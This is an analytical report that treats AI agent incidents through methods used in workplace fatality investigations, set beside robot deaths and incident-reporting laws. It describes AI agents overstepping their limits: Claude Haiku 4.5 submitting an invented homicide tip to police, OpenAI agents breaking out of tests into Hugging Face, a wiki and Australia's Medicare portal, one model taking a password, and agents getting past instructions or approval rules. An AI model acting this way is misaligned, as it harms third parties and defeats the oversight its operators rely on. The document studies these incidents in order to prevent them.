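The table sorts the known facts into the fields of a FACE report. An entry is "documented" if Anthropic or the police stated it, "inferred" if it follows from what they stated, and "missing" if neither the police nor the press accounts of Anthropic's report provide it.

| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Automated test on randomly selected web pages | Documented |
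| Agent | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Documented |
| Agent | Scaffolding, settings and full instructions | Missing |
| Before the tip | The task the model had set itself, and its written reasoning | Missing |
| The act | An invented sighting, sent at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July without a name or contact details | Documented |
| Safeguards at Anthropic | Instructions against five kinds of action | Documented |
| Safeguards at Anthropic | No effective check on a form before the model sent it | Inferred |
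| Safeguards at the police | A spam label on the tip | Documented |
| Safeguards at the police | The reason for that label | Missing |
| Harm | The tip never reached homicide detectives, and the police saw no sign of a break-in | Documented |
| Harm | Whatever else the same test sent to other websites | Missing |
| Discovery | By Anthropic on 28 September | Documented |
| Discovery | Through its review of old transcripts | Inferred |
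| Notice to the police | 7 October | Documented, but Anthropic gives 8 October |
| Contributing factors | A gap in the instructions, random choice of pages, live internet access, late detection | Inferred |
| Recommendations | Anthropic's changes to its own tests, tools and training | Documented |

Only four of the 16 entries are blank, but they are the ones an investigator would need most. Although the time of the tip is known to the minute, the accounts lack evidence of why the model sent it and how often it did similar things.

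Anthropic presumably has three of the four missing entries, since it ran the test. Although it has good reason to keep quiet about a flaw in another organisation's server, its wish to protect such systems doesn't justify withholding a model's reasoning about a tip form, because an attacker couldn't use that reasoning.

The evidence for the documented entries also varies. Police records confirm that the tip existed, when it arrived and that it went to spam. Anthropic is the only source for the test, the instructions and the date of discovery. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company wrote the report, ran the investigation and makes the product. This doesn't make the account false, and the admission about the instructions is unflattering to the company. But a FACE investigator would have interviewed the people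 who wrote those instructions.

### Coding the factors

The next table codes each factor using Ezell and colleagues' scheme for agents and applies the but-for test to it. The codes and but-for answers are inferences.

| Factor | Agent scheme | Would the police still have received the tip? |
|---|---|---|
| The model sent an invented sighting | Possible cognitive error, type unknown | No |
| The instructions did not rule out forms | Contextual or system factor | Probably not |
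| The test could land on any page, including a police page | Contextual factor | No, but another organisation might have received something similar |
| The test ran on the live internet | Contextual factor | No |
| Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and nine more to report it | No category | Yes |

### Why the model sent it

Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic as saying that the model "appears to have only been producing example content" and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. Anthropic added that its view of these cases could change with further analysis.

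The empty contact fields may not support this. A person who wanted to deceive the police would probably have given a name, but the model had been instructed not to enter personal data. If it was following that instruction, it would have left the fields empty whatever it was trying to do.

If Anthropic is right, the model may not have realised that a real police force would receive the form, which would be an error of understanding. If it did realise this and sent the form anyway, the error was in its decision-making. The model's written reasoning might support one explanation but could not settle the matter alone, as Anthropic found with its cybersecurity incidents. An investigator could also run the model many times on a saved copy of the page, with a clear notice in half the runs that detectives read every tip. If the notice made the model hold back, better information about the form would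 probably help. If it made no difference, the problem is more than missing information. Until someone runs such a test, "unknown" is the right code.

### The gap in the instructions

The omission of forms from the instructions is the best-documented factor, because Anthropic pointed it out itself, but it is hard to classify. In Ezell and colleagues' scheme, a developer's standing instructions are a system factor, while the definition of a particular task is a contextual one, and "Claude was instructed" could refer to either. The difference matters for finding related cases, since a standing instruction with the same gap might have applied to many other tests.

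Whoever wrote the five prohibitions had evidently thought about the damage a model could do on a stranger's website. Forms are so common that a test on random pages was bound to include some, and a model asked to perform a task on a page that offered little else to do would be likely to fill one in. The gap was foreseeable, like the climb over the low wall in Ionia. One of the existing prohibitions might even have covered the tip. A careful reader could have counted it as "destructive", because a false statement about a homicide can waste detectives' time or bring suspicion on an innocent person.

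A sixth prohibition would probably have worked, but another case from the same Anthropic report is a reason for doubt. The Associated Press describes a model that submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. If that model was instructed to stop, an instruction alone might not have stopped Haiku 4.5 either.

Anthropic seems to take a similar view. According to a Korean summary on a software developers' forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들* (2026), the company thinks it might have avoided some of the failures if its test tasks had clearly stated the targets, the permitted actions and the network's limits. But it notes that vague tasks come up every day in real use, so it also relies on training and automatic filters. A user who asks an agent to "try out this page" will rarely think to add a rule about forms.

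### The live connection

In Anthropic's earlier cybersecurity incidents, the internet connection was open by mistake. Here it was almost certainly deliberate, because the model needed it to perform tasks on randomly selected web pages. If an investigator filed both under "unintended internet access", the company would look for a faulty setting that did not exist in this case.

Of the changes in the but-for table, cutting the connection would most clearly have prevented the false tip. On a saved copy of the page, the model could have invented the same sighting and pressed the same button, but no police force would have received anything. The rewritten program on Wanda Holbrook's production line was a change of the same kind. However, a saved page doesn't respond as a live one does, and Rijo reports that Anthropic leaves internet access on in some tests so that it can grade Claude on real-world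 tasks.

### Eighty-one days

The delay was not a but-for cause of the tip. It began after the model had pressed the button, so the police would have received the tip anyway. But a contributing factor can also make harm more severe, and the delay could have done so. If the tip had reached a detective, the detective would have gone 81 days without being told it was invented.

The police spoke of a "two-month delay in detecting and reporting". The two parts are very unequal:

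- From the tip on 18 July to its discovery on 28 September was 72 days.
- From the discovery to the notice on 7 October was nine days.

So nearly nine-tenths of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. This may be partly because of the order in which the company searched. As Rijo describes it, the review of transcripts began in July with cybersecurity tests and later widened to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In those other runs, Anthropic first looked for incidents as serious as the earlier break-ins, and turned to lesser cases only after finding none. That order makes sense if the main fear is more break-ins, but it delayed the search for incidents like a false statement to the police.

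The remaining nine days need a different explanation. A note in Anthropic's report dates the notice to 8 October, "as soon as our technical review was complete". The police give 7 October, as does CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Both dates could be right, since Bot Mutiny cites a report that the two sides met the day after the first notice, and Anthropic may have handed over its findings then. Either way, the company finished its review before sharing the finding. A review can establish why a model did something, but the police could have disregarded the tip knowing only its date and text.

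The agent scheme leaves out the organisation running the agent, so an investigator who used only that scheme would miss the part of the incident that angered the police most.

### Minimal impact, unacceptable delay

Anthropic judged that the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact". On the known facts, that is true of the tip, since the main harm was the time police spent tracing it and meeting the company. Under the OECD's definitions, the tip itself is closer to a hazard than an incident, because it could plausibly have led to harm but apparently misled no one.

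Hutchinson reports that the police objected that such cases involve real victims and grieving families, and that Anthropic's systems must not affect the city's systems without the city's knowledge. They did not claim that the tip had derailed an investigation. Their position is compatible with Anthropic's, because Anthropic was describing the outcome and the police were describing how the company had behaved before anyone knew what the outcome would be.

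An unexplained spam label made much of the difference between them. The form evidently accepted anonymous tips, so the empty fields alone should not have triggered the label. They may have contributed, in which case Anthropic's rule against entering personal data accidentally helped protect the police. This is speculation, but it shows why the outcome is poor evidence about Anthropic's safeguards. Even without the label, the damage might have been modest because the tip named nobody, whereas a tip naming a real person would have been far more dangerous.

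"Minimal" is harder to assess for the report as a whole. Rijo notes that Anthropic did not publish how many incidents there were, how many transcripts it had reviewed or how often the behaviour occurred. Readers can't tell whether this was the only false statement of its kind or one of hundreds that were filtered as spam.

### Anthropic's response

Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Bot Mutiny reports that the company also moved some public evaluations offline or stopped running them, and began moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment. It also built tools that blocked every case in the report in its tests. That result is weaker than it sounds, because the engineers knew the cases in advance. A fairer test would use incidents discovered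 after the tools were finished.

The company also changed its training. It attributed most of the behaviour in the report to "persistence", its term for a model working around a restriction when it can't finish a task as given. The police tip doesn't fit this description well. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that a restriction blocked the model, and its instructions had left it free to use forms. Training a model to stop at obstacles may therefore do little to prevent a case like this one, where the model should have stopped even though it met no obstacle. Suspending internet access does prevent such a case, but only in Anthropic's evaluations and only while the suspension lasts.

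### What an outside investigator would still need to ask

Anthropic could answer most of the open questions from its own records:

- What task had the model set itself, and what did it write before sending the form?
- How many other forms did this test submit, to whom, and did it keep running between July and September?
- Did the people who wrote the instructions consider forms and decide to allow them, or did they overlook them?
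- Could the scaffolding tell reading a page from sending something to it? If so, a block on sending would have been possible without cutting the connection.
- Was the July run among the roughly 481 million transcripts that Anthropic had scanned by early September? In Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company wrote that this pool included many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. If the run was in it, the scan may have flagged the transcript and passed over it as less serious than a break-in. The cause of the delay would then be the threshold for concern and not a gap in the search.
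- Who knew about the tip between 28 September and 7 October, and did anyone suggest calling the police sooner?

The police would have to explain why the tip went to spam and whether software or a person put it there. They could also search their records for similar messages. They knew this one came from an AI model only because its developer told them, and other companies' agents may have used the same form.

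## Turning findings into safeguards

Anthropic's responses to the false police tip, from cutting off internet access to changing its training, do not all protect equally well. Safety specialists rank such choices by a scheme called the hierarchy of controls. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls* lists five levels, from the most effective to the least. Applied to a robot cell, they look like this:

1. Elimination removes the hazard. If a sensor never gets dirty, nobody has to go in to clean it.
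2. Substitution replaces the hazard with a smaller one, such as a weaker robot.
3. Engineering controls keep the hazard and the person apart, as a fence with an interlocked gate does.
4. Administrative controls change how people work, through training, procedures and warning signs.
5. Personal protective equipment, such as a helmet, reduces the injury.

The top three levels rank higher because they work without much human effort. A fence protects even a worker who is tired or has forgotten the rule. NIOSH adds that elimination and substitution are the hardest to fit into an existing process, but may be the simplest and cheapest options at the design stage. This is a problem for investigators, who arrive years after that stage, when the best remedies have become the most expensive.

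### What the robot reports recommended

Five documents on robot deaths and injuries contain 32 separate recommendations. The sorting below is an inference.

| Document | Engineering | Rules, training and warnings | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIOSH, report on the 1984 death | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| NIOSH, alert on the same death | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| MIFACE, moulding machine death | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Washington State FACE Program, forklift death | 0 | 2 | 0 |
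| Washington's alert on demolition robots, as Schoonover and colleagues list it | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 21 | 2 |

About two-thirds of the recommendations depend on people behaving differently. Some of the sorting is debatable. For example, NIOSH listed floor markings and better lighting under design, but they count here as warnings because they help only someone who looks. None of the documents recommends protective equipment, presumably because a helmet would give little protection against a robot arm. None proposes removing the hazard entirely. NIOSH comes closest by recommending instruments that diagnose faults from outside the robot's reach, which would remove one reason for going in.

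Counting recommendations exaggerates the emphasis on training, because investigators tend to split training into many small points. MIFACE called engineering controls the employer's "first choice" and wrote that chains, signs and flashing lights may supplement a safeguard but never replace it.

The forklift report is the clearest example of investigators falling back on training. The forklift already carried warnings against standing under raised forks, but they still recommended more instruction and checking. Their advice went to employers, who can retrain staff within a week but can't rewrite a forklift's program. NIOSH had also addressed its 1984 alert to robot designers, and a letter to the forklift's manufacturer might have done more than more training.

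Investigators of firefighters' deaths, who use the FACE method, show the same tendency. Marsh, Webb and Kline (2020), in *Summary of Recommendations from the Fire Fighter Fatality Investigation and Prevention Program*, counted 1,067 recommendations in 282 reports from 2006–2014. For deaths from injuries, the most common recommendations concerned training, followed by operating procedures and incident command. This emphasis is easier to justify for firefighters than for factory workers, because firefighters can't be fenced off from the fire.

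### What the repairs cost

After several of the deaths, employers chose their own safety fixes, which were often better than the official advice. These fixes differ in how much they interrupt production, which affects whether workers will put up with them.

The die-casting plant closed the gaps around its robot with a fence. This blocked the shortcut, but scrap would still have collected on the floor, and workers would still have had a reason to go in without stopping the robot. The plant ran day and night, and NIOSH noted that employees had recently been working six days a week. The robot took about a minute per casting, so stopping it for five minutes to clear scrap would have meant about five fewer castings.

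The bottling plant's long-handled tool for cutting away plastic costs almost nothing and takes no time from production, but somebody has to fetch it. The company also trained workers to press the emergency stop first. A wrapping film that doesn't tear would be better still, because there would be no plastic to remove.

The new program on Wanda Holbrook's line doesn't require technicians to do anything extra. In *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan, 2021), Judge Jarbou compared the reprogrammed line to a single zone with many entrances. Opening any door now stops more robots than before, but the extra lost production may be smaller than it seems, because parts pass from zone to zone and the neighbouring robots would soon have run out of work anyway.

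No figures for lost production are available for any of these repairs, so it is impossible to say which was the best value. But interruptions to work matter for safety too, because workers may bypass a safeguard that causes them. Suppose, as an invented example, that a safeguard prevents 95% of injuries when workers use it, but they bypass it on 40% of entries. If the danger is the same on every entry, it prevents 57% of injuries (0.95 × 0.6). A safeguard that prevents only 70% but that nobody bypasses would be better. This fits NIOSH's criteria for a good engineering control, which should be hard to tamper with, need little action from the user and not make the work more difficult.

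### How findings reach safety standards

A safety standard can reach every plant that buys a robot, whereas an investigator's advice reaches one plant or, with luck, the readers of a bulletin. The main American standard is ANSI/RIA R15.06, named after the American National Standards Institute and the robot industry's trade association. Its 1992 edition and 1999 revision both came out before the moulding machine death of 2001.

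According to MIFACE, the 1999 text of the standard already covered the circumstances of that death. It called for safeguards that kept people out of the robot's space during automatic operation, or stopped the robot while any part of a person's body was inside. It also named human error and deliberate acts by staff as sources of danger. A plant could either install the standard's own safeguards or carry out a full risk assessment, which began by listing every foreseeable task and its dangers as if no safeguards existed. The employer had done neither, and compliance was voluntary.

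In this case the standard influenced the report, since MIFACE based its recommendations on the standard's clauses. It is harder to document reports influencing standards. NIOSH lists contributing to updated robot standards among its robotics centre's future tasks, and OSHA's *Robotics*, a guidance page for employers, includes three FACE reports as case studies. The 2012 edition of R15.06 adopted the international standard ISO 10218, which was revised in 2025 to include earlier guidance on robots that share space with people. It is unclear whether any FACE report shaped that revision.

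### Did the recommendations work?

The best evidence on whether anyone follows FACE's advice comes from firefighters. By February 2006, NIOSH had investigated 324 incidents in which firefighters died and had made more than 600 recommendations. It regularly sent its reports to all of the roughly 30,000 US fire departments. For *Fire Fighter Fatality Investigation and Prevention Program* (2010), Peterson, Witt and colleagues surveyed departments in 2006 about 17 common, specific recommendations and held focus groups with frontline firefighters.

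Most departments knew of the programme and followed its recommendations. The largest shortfalls were in small and volunteer departments, which lacked the money for equipment and preparation. These findings are encouraging but weak evidence, because the departments reported on themselves. NIOSH also bases much of its advice on existing standards, so a department may have followed a recommendation without having learned it from a FACE report. In addition, three of the seven authors worked for NIOSH or had previously worked there.

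Evidence that fire departments followed recommendations also doesn't show that the recommendations saved lives. Peterson and colleagues put firefighter deaths at about 100 a year, and Marsh and colleagues give 742 for 2006–2014, or about 82 a year. But the number of building fires had been falling since before the programme began, so the difference can't be attributed to the programme. Marsh and colleagues also found that the leading recommendations hardly changed between 1998–2005 and 2006–2014. This could have happened even if the advice worked, because investigators go only where someone has died, and departments that followed the advice would be less likely to receive a visit.

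A comparison of US states over 22 years comes closer to measuring lives saved. After adjustment for other differences, rates of fatal falls were about 8% lower in states with FACE funding, with a margin of error from 16% lower to no change. The estimate for electrocutions was also 8% lower, but its margin of error included a small increase. These estimates assume that funding takes one year to affect deaths from falls and three years to affect deaths from electrocution. If the analysts chose those delays because they fitted the data best, the results are more likely to be due to chance.

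Robot deaths are too rare for such a study. If FACE prevented 8% of them, it would save about one life every eight years at the rate Layne found, an effect too small to distinguish from chance. The case for the robot recommendations therefore rests on engineering reasoning, which is strong for a fence but much weaker for a refresher course.

### The hierarchy applied to agents

Extending the hierarchy to AI agents is an inference. The PocketOS deletion, in which an agent used a token meant for managing web domains to erase a company's database and backups, has a possible remedy at each level:

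| Level | Remedy | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Withhold the access: issue a token that can't delete data | The agent has no other route to the data |
| Substitution | Let the agent work on a copy | Someone checks the changes before they go live |
| Engineering | Require approval at a boundary: software holds each deletion until a person agrees | The person reads the request |
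| Administrative | Instruct the model never to delete live data | The model obeys |
| Protective equipment | Keep backups that the agent can't reach | Someone notices the loss in time |

Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions combines an engineering control with an administrative one. Software enforces the pause, but a person makes the decision and may approve from habit. Approval will probably work better for a few serious actions than for hundreds of trivial ones.

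There is little evidence for this ranking. Replit's agent disobeyed its instructions and Amazon's Kiro got past an approval rule, but these cases are known because the safeguards failed, and nobody counts the times an instruction worked. Clearer information can help, but in Anthropic's reruns it restrained one model much more than another. The main argument for withholding access is that it works whatever the model decides. NIOSH makes the same argument for fences, which work regardless of what a worker remembers.

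Withholding access from an AI agent differs from cutting a robot's power because the agent can still look for another way to act. If it lacks one permission, it may find a password or use another tool. Mythos 5, for example, took a password from an outside system.

Cutting a robot's power ends most of the danger, though stored energy can still cause injury. An agent's emails, scheduled tasks and uploaded code can keep causing harm after the agent has stopped.

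In lockout, the worker who could be hurt puts the lock on the machine and keeps the key. The people an AI agent could hurt are often strangers with no control over it, so the person who can keep it shut down has less to lose.

A plant locks out a robot for a short time, while it isn't producing anything. An agent can't work without its access, so its situation is more like that of a robot being programmed with the power on. The robot runs at slow speed during that work, and the equivalent for an agent might be a limit on how many records it can change before a person looks at the result.

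The last step of lockout, checking that the isolation has worked, is easy to apply to AI agents. Before giving an agent its access token, a company can try to delete a dummy record with the token to check that the deletion is blocked.

### Testing remedies on teams of agents

Researchers can test recommendations for agents before anyone issues them, which is an advantage over recommendations for robots. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied why a team of agents can behave less safely than a single agent running on the same model, and tested a range of remedies.

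In the main test, agents had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 invented patient records to learn from, and the researchers tested the software on another 100, 28 of which were sepsis cases. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents had a safety goal of catching at least 95% of the sepsis cases and a business goal of keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

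No software could both catch 95% of cases and stay within budget. Catching 95% means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to $1,445 even if the software makes no mistakes. Within the budget, it could treat only 14 patients and so catch at most half the cases. The agents had to choose between the goals, and the researchers compared a lone agent's choice with a team's. In the team, a project manager divided the work into eight parts and gave one to each of eight programmers, who could not message each other. The researchers used five of Anthropic's models and typically ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

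With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software caught a smaller share of the sepsis cases than the lone agent's did, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6. The order changed on a second task, in which agents built a program to recommend 50 news articles and the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, three points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of a team on another task.

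The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished software, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. When the researchers controlled for these behaviours, 84% of the gap on the sepsis task disappeared.

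That figure does not prove causation, as Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge, because they observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random. The model reading the transcripts also had each run's outcome, which could have biased its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation. On the news task, the same behaviours explained only 16% of the gap, and that result could have been due to chance.

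The evidence on the remedies is stronger because the researchers assigned them at random. The table shows the gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points, averaged over the five models. The score is the share of sepsis cases caught or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
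| One programmer named as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document written by the manager | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document together | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Lone agent, for comparison | 24.1 | 12.4 |

Only the combination of a safety lead and a document worked reliably. The lead was responsible for the whole system and had authority to change anyone's code. The document did not lead to more testing, so it seems to have worked differently, by making each agent more cautious. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. It also did not reliably help to tell every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety, which is roughly what a factory does when it reminds all its staff to follow the rules.

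A third task, writing consulting proposals, gave some support. Only Opus 4.1 showed a clear gap between the team and the lone agent on this task, and adding an independent ethics lead raised the team's proposals above the lone agent's on an ethics score.

The safety score doesn't reliably measure good judgement, because software that treats every patient, at $4,000 each, catches every case of sepsis and gets a perfect score. Nearly a third of the sepsis runs had perfect scores, so some of the gain may come from indiscriminate treatment. The experiment also covers models from only one company. All the remedies it tests are administrative controls (roles, instructions and reviews), so it shows which of these work best, but not whether any works as well as withholding access.

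Even so, no one has comparable evidence for any recommendation in the robot reports. The results also show how easily a single case can mislead. An investigator who had seen only the sepsis task would have advised every company to name a safety lead, but that advice would have achieved almost nothing on the news task. Before publishing such advice, an investigator could try it on the task that went wrong and then on a few unrelated ones. About 30 runs per model were enough here because the differences were large, but testing for a rare harm would take far more.

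## Who must report, who investigates and what is published

An American employer whose worker dies on the job must tell OSHA, or the state agency that takes its place, within eight hours of learning of the death. The limit is 24 hours for a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye. An inspector usually visits, and the agency has six months to cite the employer. FACE then investigates only a few of the deaths, and its reports name nobody and carry no penalty.

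The trigger for that first call works because it is crude. A plant manager who finds a man crushed by a robot can make the call without knowing why the robot moved or whether anyone broke a rule. Most of the laws on AI incidents require a harder judgement.

### What FACE gains and loses by staying out of enforcement

A foreman who tells an OSHA inspector that his crew often skips lockout may be providing evidence for a fine. He risks less by telling a FACE investigator, who needs the information more. FACE can also make recommendations where no rule applies, as MIFACE did after the 2001 moulding machine death.

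Schoonover and colleagues call FACE's inquiries "voluntary anonymous investigations". Employers can refuse to take part, as most of those FACE approached in Michigan did. Because the plants are anonymous, readers also can't check whether an employer that promised a new fence installed it.

FACE is separate from the compulsory system but also depends on it. MIFACE uses the regulator's hotline to learn of deaths quickly, and the regulator's files when an employer refuses a visit. Copying FACE for AI agents without compulsory reporting would leave out part of the system that FACE relies on.

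Most of the 41 robot deaths that Layne counted probably have no full report. There seems to be no published count of full reports, and several more may exist, but OSHA's guidance page for employers lists only three FACE reports as robot case studies. The deaths at the Nebraska carousel and the Michigan moulding machine each got a site visit and a full report. The Washington forklift death got a preliminary narrative, and Wanda Holbrook's got a short summary.

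### FACE after the 2025 staff cuts

In April 2025 the US health department eliminated about 850 of NIOSH's 1,000 jobs, and in May it reinstated 328 people, according to *NIOSH Is Restored, Yet Uncertainty Clouds Agency’s Future* by LHSFNA, a health and safety fund for construction labourers. CBS News' *Worker safety agency NIOSH lays off most remaining staff* reports that by then NIOSH had stopped accepting new requests to investigate firefighters' injuries and workplace health hazards.

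The administration reversed the cuts in January 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *US Reverses Deep Cuts to Safety Agency, Reinstating Hundreds* (2026) reported. UCSF's *Victory! NIOSH Staff Reinstated!* puts the restored positions at about 873 and NIOSH's 2026 funding at $366.8 million. Not all staff returned. AIHA's *Preserve NIOSH* (2026), lobbying notes from an association of workplace health specialists, put the loss at 20% or more in February and described many departments as short-staffed. ISHN reported that the 2027 budget proposal would eliminate core NIOSH functions.

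FACE still investigates deaths, at least through the states. Kentucky's programme published its report on an electrocution in 2026, and NIOSH's *About State Fatality Assessment and Control Evaluation (FACE) Programs* lists eight states with current programmes: California, Kentucky, Louisiana, Massachusetts, Michigan, New York, Oregon and Washington. The list does not include Ohio, which had as many robot deaths as Michigan in Layne's count, or Nebraska and Iowa, which had programmes in 1999. NIOSH's own team would be responsible for investigating a robot death in any of those three states, and it is unclear whether that team has made a site visit since the layoffs.

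FACE is therefore only partly independent. The programme is separate from OSHA, so OSHA's inspectors cannot decide its findings, but the health department can still dismiss its investigators.

### What AI companies must report

In July 2025 only China and the European Union required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. Some US states have since passed their own laws, but no federal law clearly requires a company to report an agent that breaks out of its test environment (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026).

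| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA, for comparison | Employers | A death at work | 8 hours | Now |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay" | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Makers of such models who signed it | A "serious incident" | 2 to 15 days, by type | As above |
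| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring | A "serious incident" | 2 to 15 days, by type | In practice from December 2027 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier (the most advanced) models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act; Illinois, SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | Essentially as in California | 72 hours | Start of 2027 |

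The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm that results. As quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the definition covers incidents in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law on fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The firm adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

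The code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, specifies what counts as "undue delay". Once a company learns that its model was involved, it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

The reporting duty in Article 73, which covers high-risk systems, was due to apply from August 2026. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU has since postponed the main duties for such systems to 2 December 2027, and for some to August 2028. Until those dates, the reporting duty will probably have little to apply to.

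California's definition is narrower than Europe's. It covers loss of control of a model, and tampering with or theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), if this hurts somebody. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one event. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its own developer to get around the developer's controls, even if nobody is hurt, provided that this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

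The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives incident reporting two main purposes, early warning and accountability. Different organisations handle these in American workplaces, but in Europe one report has to serve both, so a company that explains its own failure thoroughly also gives that information to the regulator that may penalise it. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's template for general-purpose models makes clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should ease companies' fear that reporting will count as admitting fault, but the regulator can presumably still use the facts they report.

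### Incidents below the thresholds

In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI told the public and the EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Whether it had to report the incident to the Office is disputed. Fischer and Presta think the hack arguably falls outside the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident, since nobody was hurt and no critical infrastructure failed. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report this incident, but that the duty may not cover future ones.

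If lawyers can't agree after three months of public discussion, a company's security team can't be expected to settle the matter in five days.

The AI Office has also sought information beyond the report. It gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic as the first test of the rules. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Office wrote to both companies because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. The power to demand records makes up for a vague reporting threshold only if the regulator has heard of the incident.

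From mid-May 2026, OpenAI agents took over DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, and made more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI had known for weeks when outside researchers published the evidence. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI said it had kept quiet because the event was "similar to the ones we'd shared". Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the EU code OpenAI signed sets no deadline for reporting an event of this kind. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws wouldn't cover such events.

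Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met the state laws' reporting threshold. By the same reading, those laws would also not cover the false tip to the Philadelphia police, and probably not the PocketOS deletion, since losing one company's database does far less than $1 billion in damage. The European rule might cover the PocketOS deletion as serious harm to property, but it requires the model's maker to report, and the maker may not know what a customer's agent did with a customer's token. None of these rules requires the customer to report.

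A lower threshold would bring in more cases and much more paperwork. OSHA limits the paperwork by asking for very little at first: who died, where and when. An AI law could require a short notice whenever an agent enters a system without permission or damages one, regardless of the harm, and a full report only if the regulator asks. This proposal is an inference from the workplace rule. The notices would still overwhelm a small office if agents get past access controls thousands of times a day, and nobody outside the companies knows whether they do.

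### The Medicare portal breach

The best record of what late notice costs comes from Australia, and no reporting law produced it. In November 2026 a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament because a senator had asked for them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence:

- **19 June:** An internal OpenAI agent, working without the usual safeguards of a public model, was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurer, and retrieved public and non-public data.
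- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, after going back over billions of test and training runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public.
- **11 September:** Staff found the email in a daily sweep of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** They confirmed that the weakness was real.

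The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learned of it nine days after the email.

The email came 83 days after the breach. It seems that nobody noticed the breach for the first 54 days, which was a failure of monitoring. None of the AI deadlines in the table would have shortened this period, because they all run from discovery. For the remaining 29 days, OpenAI knew about the breach but the agency that could fix the problem did not.

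The agent itself seems to have done little damage. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no sign of access to patients' records or of deleted data. But according to OpenAI's email, the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, without an account or password. Anyone else who found it between June and mid-September could have used it to cause harm.

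Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI later apologised and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of finishing its investigation first. Anthropic had also said that it didn't tell the Philadelphia police for nine days because it wanted to finish investigating first. A robot manufacturer that discovered a faulty gate switch would warn the plants that had one before it knew why the switch had failed.

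The breach probably met neither definition of a reportable incident in the new laws. If it had, a 72-hour limit starting on 12 August would have required a report by 15 August, 26 days before the email, and California's 15-day limit would have required a report two weeks before it. The report would have gone to a state government or the EU, and none of these rules requires a company to tell the victim. For agents that get into other people's systems, a duty to tell the victim looks like the most useful one to add.

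The Australian side also lost time. A tip from a large AI company should not have to wait in a general inbox for the daily check, although OpenAI could also have phoned. The documents show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to, so a government, like a company, can have a reason to keep a breach quiet.

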